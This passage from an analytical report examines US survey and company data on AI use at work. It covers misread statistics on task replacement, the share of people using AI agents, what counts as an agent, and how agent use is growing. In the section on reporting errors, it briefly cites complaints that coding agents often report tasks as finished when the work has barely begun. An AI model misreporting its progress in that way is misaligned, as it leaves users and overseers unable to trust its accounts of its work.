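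In a made-up example, 80% of AI users with desk jobs and 30% of those with other jobs are work-oriented, whatever access they have. If 75% of people with employer-paid access and 40% of free-tier users had desk jobs, 67.5% of the first group and 50% of the second would be work-oriented. That gap of about 18 points, which comes entirely from the kind of job, is nearly half of the real gap between 76% and 38%. To produce the real figures, 92% of people with employer-paid access and only 16% of free-tier users would need to have desk jobs. So the kind of job probably explains a good part of the gap but not all of it.

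Comparing people within the same occupation would show how much of the gap remains. Outside researchers can't do that with the current download of the March data because Epoch AI removed the industry and occupation columns in August. Epoch AI broke down who pays by occupation in its July analysis, but the groups contain 49 to 207 people, and it warns that they can indicate only large differences.

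Copilot complicates all of these explanations because it was the leading paid service among both work-oriented and personal users, which Epoch AI thinks likely reflects its bundling with Microsoft 365. Many people with "employer-paid AI" may just have had an office job with a Microsoft license, without anyone deciding that they should use AI. Epoch AI could check this by leaving out people whose only employer-paid service was Copilot. If those with ChatGPT or Claude through work were still twice as likely as free-tier users to be work-oriented, bundling would not be the main reason for the difference.

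Some of the gap may also arise because employers usually provide accounts for work, and people may avoid asking about personal matters, such as a rash or a divorce, on an account their company can inspect. For all these reasons, a company that bought subscriptions for its free-tier users should not expect the share of them who are work-oriented to rise from 38% to 76%.

### What "one in five workers" means

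Ipsos asked the 719 employed AI users whether there were parts of their job that they used to do themselves and that AI now did for them. It also asked whether they had started new tasks at work that they wouldn't have done without AI. Epoch AI reported the same questions for work-oriented users only:

| | All employed AI users | Work-oriented users |
|---|---|---|
| AI now does parts of the job they used to do | 20% | 27% |
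| They have started new tasks because of AI | 15% | 21% |

The question behind the 20% figure went only to people who had used AI in the past week, but news reports presented the result as a share of all full-time workers. Wilkins, in *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work*, writes that one in five full-time American workers say AI has taken over parts of their job. If about 56% of workers had used AI that week, and the rest would have answered no, the share of all workers is about 11%, or one in nine.

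The AI policy expert Nicolas Miailhe saw the result as a sign of "labor market restructuring happening in real time". He told NBC News that replacement seemed to be outpacing augmentation, where AI helps people do more, and that governments probably had less time to respond than they realized. Caroline Falkman Olsson, a lead researcher at Epoch AI, was more cautious, telling NBC News that "we do see augmentation and automation effects" but that she thought the changes needed more detailed study.

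The cautious reading fits the questions better. Everyone who answered them still had a job, so the survey could not count anyone who had lost one to AI. "Parts of your job" could also mean very small tasks. Epoch AI gives the example of an employee who has AI summarize a document instead of reading it. That employee has more time for other work and isn't on the way to being replaced.

Miailhe is right that more people reported losing tasks to AI than gaining them, and the difference is too large to be chance. But this comparison counts people and doesn't measure how much work they lost or gained. One person may have stopped writing meeting notes while another started building software. The questions also leave out people who use AI to do the same tasks faster or better, which many would call augmentation.

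Slightly more than half of the work-oriented users who had gained tasks had also lost some, but most of those who had lost tasks had not gained any. About 11% to 13% of work-oriented users therefore reported both changes, about 35% to 37% reported at least one, and nearly two-thirds reported neither.

Gallup's February survey offers more direct but mixed evidence about jobs. Kemp reports that employees in organizations that had adopted AI were more likely than others to say their employer was hiring (34% against 28%), but also more likely to say it was cutting staff (23% against 16%). In organizations with at least 10,000 employees, adoption was associated with more cuts and less growth. Where AI had been adopted, 33% of employees reported cuts and 30% reported growth, compared with 23% and 36% where it had not. These comparisons can't show that AI was the cause, because large companies that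 adopt AI may differ from the others in many ways.

### Work once given to other people

Epoch AI found in July that, for one in five of all workers, AI now did all or nearly all of some task they had once given to a coworker or contractor. With 1,103 respondents, the margin of error is a little over two percentage points.

Epoch AI asked about ten tasks, chosen from a US Labor Department database of occupations to represent common office and knowledge work. The tasks workers had most often handed over to AI were data analysis (7.1% of workers), reading work documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%). A longer list would probably have raised the 20% total by giving people more chances to say yes.

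The 20% figure doesn't measure how much work moved from people to AI. Five members of one team could all report the loss of the same contractor, and a worker could report a task that used to take a colleague ten minutes a month. Epoch AI notes that handing a task to AI doesn't necessarily displace a worker.

AI usually did only part of a task. Among workers who did each task, the share using AI for it ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing computer systems or software. Only 10% said AI did all or nearly all of the work in software and systems design, and the figure was below 7% for every other task.

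Two findings on data analysis seem to conflict. More than 7% of all workers said that AI had taken over data analysis from someone else, while fewer than 7% of those who analyze data said that AI did all or nearly all of it. People were most likely describing different amounts of work. For example, a manager who used to send spreadsheets to a contractor for cleaning may now have AI do all the cleaning, while still doing most of the analysis themselves.

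Workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI helped with part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. This doesn't prove that handing over more of a task saves more time, because people may hand over the tasks that AI is already good at. In both groups, about one in six tasks took longer with AI than before. Some workers may have spent the extra time fixing mistakes, while others may have chosen to do the task more thoroughly.

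At work, 66% of AI outputs needed only minor edits or none, including 6% that needed none. Workers heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. Light editing doesn't prove that the output was good, since a busy person may accept a mediocre draft. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and whether they saved time.

Gallup's latest results also suggest that AI changes particular tasks more than whole jobs. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users report spending less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, but most report no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes.

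## Use of AI agents

Ipsos listed agents last among the ways of interacting with AI: "Used an AI system that autonomously completed tasks (e.g., autonomous AI agent)". In the Ipsos topline, 9% of the 1,032 AI users (about 93 people) selected this option. NBC's April story, which NBC News Clone reposted, gives 8%, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. The lower figure is consistent with Epoch AI's practice of removing people who claimed to subscribe to the invented service.

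### How "one in twelve" spread

In the survey, 8% of AI users said they had "ever" used an agent. NBC's story correctly describes the 8% as a share of AI users, but wrongly says they had used an agent "in the past week". Someone who tried an agent once in 2025 and used only ChatGPT's ordinary chat in the week of the survey would be part of the 8%.

Renan Araujo, director of programs at the nonprofit Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made the opposite mistake in the same story when he told NBC, "One in 12 Americans has used an autonomous AI agent." He had the period right, but the 8% is a share of AI users, who were half of adults. About 4% to 5% of adults, or 11 or 12 million people, had used an agent and had also used AI that week. One in 12 adults would be more than 22 million.

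The true share of adults who had ever used an agent must be somewhat higher, because Ipsos didn't ask people who had used no AI that week. But Araujo's figure would be right only if nearly 9% of those people had tried an agent at some point, about the same share as among AI users. That is very unlikely. His broader point is better supported. He said this capability didn't exist two years earlier, and going from nobody to more than ten million people in that time is fast.

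The 8% figure for agent use covers the 1,032 people who saw the agent option, 313 of whom had no job. The claim that one in twelve *workers* uses agents is harder to trace. It probably arose because NBC's story opens with results for "full-time workers" and Epoch AI's April report was about AI in the workplace, so a reader could easily assume that the 8% described workers too.

Neither Epoch AI nor Ipsos has published the share for workers, but the other results put a ceiling on it. Even if all 93 people who reported using an agent were among the estimated 1,280 respondents with jobs, they would be

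$$\frac{93}{1280} \approx 0.073$$

or about one in fourteen workers. This again leaves out anyone who had tried an agent but used no AI that week. The real figure is probably lower, since some of the 93 must have been students, retirees or others without a job.

### What counts as an agent

The questionnaire's explanation is circular because it gives an "autonomous AI agent" as its example of a system that completes tasks autonomously, so respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as an agent.

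Specialists don't agree on a definition of AI agents. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak et al., 2025), an economics paper, defines them as autonomous software that can perceive, reason and act in digital environments to pursue a person's goals. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, the software developer Michael Lynch (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a program, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, that connects a language model to files and computer systems. The model only produces text, and the agent turns that text into commands and edits. A week before the March interviews, Axios (2026) described agents as chatbots that can take their own actions inside digital systems.

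All three definitions involve action. A workable version is that an agent chooses its own steps toward a goal and changes something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. Here is how five common cases do on that test:

| What the AI does | Chooses its own steps? | Changes something outside the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the web before answering a question | A few | No |
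| Researches a topic for ten minutes and writes a report | Many | No |
| Finds and fixes a bug in a program | Many | Yes, it edits the code |
| Sends a summary of email and appointments every morning | Few | Barely, it only sends a message |
| Books a table at a restaurant | Several | Yes, it makes a reservation |

The coding agent and the restaurant assistant clearly count as agents, but the chatbot that searches the web doesn't. Ipsos also listed web search as a separate option, which suggests that it meant something else by "agent".

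The research mode is harder to classify. It may plan and run dozens of searches unattended, but it still returns an answer to a question, so it doesn't meet the test above. Yet "autonomously completed tasks" describes it quite well, and a respondent who ticked the option because they had used this mode would have read the question sensibly.

Whether scheduled tasks count as agent use is also debatable. Marcus's *AI agents hype versus reality redux* calls ChatGPT's scheduling feature a very minimal agent. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). With one click, a person can have it read their calendar and unread email every day and send a morning summary. The AI starts work without a new prompt, but the person has already decided what it will do and when.

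We can't tell whether someone used AI as an agent from the product alone. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics working with the company, examined records from Codex and ChatGPT. In one week of June, the AI used at least one external tool in 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns, where a turn is one request and the work that follows it. So some people use an agent product just to chat, and others get some agent-like work out of a chatbot. Even tool use is only a rough guide, since a simple question can set off a web search.

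### How people could over- or underreport

The most obvious way to overreport agent use is to count web searches. 48% of AI users had asked AI to search the web. If one in ten of them also ticked the agent option because the AI had done something by itself, they would account for nearly five of the nine percentage points for agent use. Others may have thought of a customer-service chatbot that a company calls its "virtual agent".

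People could also leave out real agents, because many agents need help and so may not seem to work "autonomously". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that the company's own coding agents finished successfully. In more than half of them, a person stepped in at least once. A programmer who had to correct an agent twice might reasonably say it hadn't worked autonomously.

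The word "completed" also sets a strict condition. Lynch complains that coding agents often report a task as finished when the work has barely begun, and someone who had only had that experience might leave the box empty. The survey's opening list of AI services also omitted some agents, including OpenClaw, which can operate a person's computer. People who used only OpenClaw could have chosen "Other", but those who said they had used no AI service never saw the agent question.

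When something is as rare as agent use, mistaken yeses usually affect the result more than mistaken noes, because far more people could make them. Suppose 6% of AI users had used an agent, but a quarter of them failed to tick the option, leaving 4.5%. If 5% of the other AI users ticked it by mistake, they would add 4.7 percentage points, and the result would be about 9% instead of 6%.

### Long tasks from short instructions

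On the survey's busiest-day scale, one instruction that keeps an agent working all afternoon counts as a single quick task. In the most extreme case, everyone who had ever used an agent belonged in the top group but chose "a little" for this reason. Heavy users would then have been 15% of AI users instead of 6%, and light users 53% instead of 62%. The actual error must have been far smaller, since many of these people probably hadn't used an agent that week and some will have chosen a higher answer anyway.

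The question about days has a similar problem. Someone who set up a morning summary in February would have received one every day in the week of the survey without typing anything. They could reasonably answer that they had used AI on seven days or on none.

The problem grows as people give agents larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long an experienced person would need for the work that individual Codex users requested. The share of users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. These percentages are rough because a language model made the estimates from the text of the requests, and the sample covered only people who let OpenAI train on their data. The twelvefold rise is more reliable, though people who joined during those months may have differed from earlier users.

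The study also found that the first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take a person over an hour. People tend to hand over most of the work at the start and then ask for adjustments, but a count of messages gives each one equal weight.

Johnston and colleagues suggest that researchers track other measures, including how long agents run and how many a person runs at once. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. The total can exceed 24 hours because the study adds up the running times of agents that work at the same time. Running time is also a flawed measure, because a slow agent scores higher than a fast one that does the same job.

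Counts of simultaneous agents depend heavily on how simultaneous use is defined. Johnston and colleagues found that about two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once during a week in June. Earlier that month, Axios reported that more than 60% of users ran more than one Codex task at once at some point in the day. Johnston and colleagues counted only requests in separate conversations that overlapped for at least 30 seconds, and a looser rule might explain the higher figure in Axios.

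Most people couldn't tell a pollster how long their agents ran. They could probably describe the largest task they gave to AI in the past week and estimate how long it would have taken them to do it themselves. Their estimates would be rough, but a survey could then distinguish someone who had an agent check a year of invoices from someone who asked for a synonym.

### Agent use since March

Epoch AI has no later figure comparable to the 8%. Its July result on delegated tasks doesn't measure agent use specifically, because workers could hand over such tasks to an ordinary chatbot, for example by pasting in a report that a colleague would previously have summarized. The notes that Epoch AI published with its October survey don't mention agents. If the monthly tracker produces an agent figure, the 8% will be a better comparison than the 9%, because Ipsos now delivers the data without people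 who select the invented service.

Company records show rapid growth from a very small base. The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June, according to Johnston and colleagues. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual users who weren't developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. Among people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) notes that most AI users were still chatting with bots.

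The 1% is compatible with the survey's 8% because Codex is only one agent, the records cover users outside the United States, and many people who had ever tried an agent wouldn't have used one in a given four weeks. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people who chose the agent option in March had used an agent only briefly or were thinking of a more limited tool, such as a research mode.

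The few individuals who used Codex used it intensively. They were at most 1% of active users, yet Codex produced 16.5% of all output tokens on personal accounts across the two products. For every 100 active users, that means one person's Codex tokens made up 16.5% of the total and everyone's ChatGPT tokens made up the other 83.5%:

$$\frac{16.5 / 1}{83.5 / 100} \approx 20$$

These totals therefore can't show how much a typical Codex user generated, but the average Codex user generated at least 20 times as many tokens there as the average person did in ChatGPT. This is some of the best evidence that a small group accounts for a large part of AI use, at least when measured in tokens.

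### Errands and research labs

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched Dots, agents meant to handle everyday errands. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the agents made little difference to the companies that run those errands. In the week of Halloween, agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries out of 320 million rides and deliveries in total, or about one in 635,000. DoorDash's chief executive said agents had placed perhaps several hundred orders since they began ordering, and Airbnb's called the number of bookings through agents "very non-material".

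These companies may miss some agents, since an agent operating a customer's web browser could look like the customer. They are also building their own AI tools, which gives them a reason to play down outside ones. But even if the true number were a hundred times Uber's count, agents would have handled only about one order in 6,000.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, explained that the median customer takes 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order food, so an agent could save almost no time. Airbnb's Brian Chesky said that planning a trip takes much longer but that 80% of travelers like doing the research. Trust is another obstacle, particularly when an agent needs a credit card number. Webster (2026) reports in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* that people's experience with AI and the pressure they are under predict who is ready to hand over control first.

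Agents seem more attractive for tedious chores. The Axios reporter who covered the Codex study has agents fill out expense reports, sort email, make hair appointments and report packages stolen from an apartment lobby. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks and save money* (2026) features consumers who say agents have simplified their lives. These accounts show what agents can be useful for, but not how many people use them that way.

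AI researchers use agents far more than the Americans surveyed. OpenAI reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day, at the prices outside developers pay, and that the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. In March, Ipsos asked Americans what they paid for an AI subscription. The highest option, "$300 or above per month", started at less than half of what the median OpenAI researcher used in a day.

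Epoch AI's finding that coding-agent use at OpenAI was doubling about every month applies only to the recent period. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, used breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change partway through the data. Growth was uneven. On OpenAI's chart, as Willison (2026) describes it, the median researcher's daily use was about $50 in April and $150 in June, stayed near that level into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the final jump began when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

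If that is right, some of the increase may reflect a higher price for each token instead of more work. But the agents' running time, which doesn't depend on prices, also rose. Before June, the agents in OpenAI's research organization worked fewer total hours than its people did. By mid-August, they did 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor.

That figure measures the agents' time, so it can't be compared with the Harvard tracker's finding that Americans spent 5.3% of work hours using generative AI in August. Someone who spent half an hour supervising three agents that each worked for eight hours would add half an hour to the tracker's total and 24 hours to OpenAI's.
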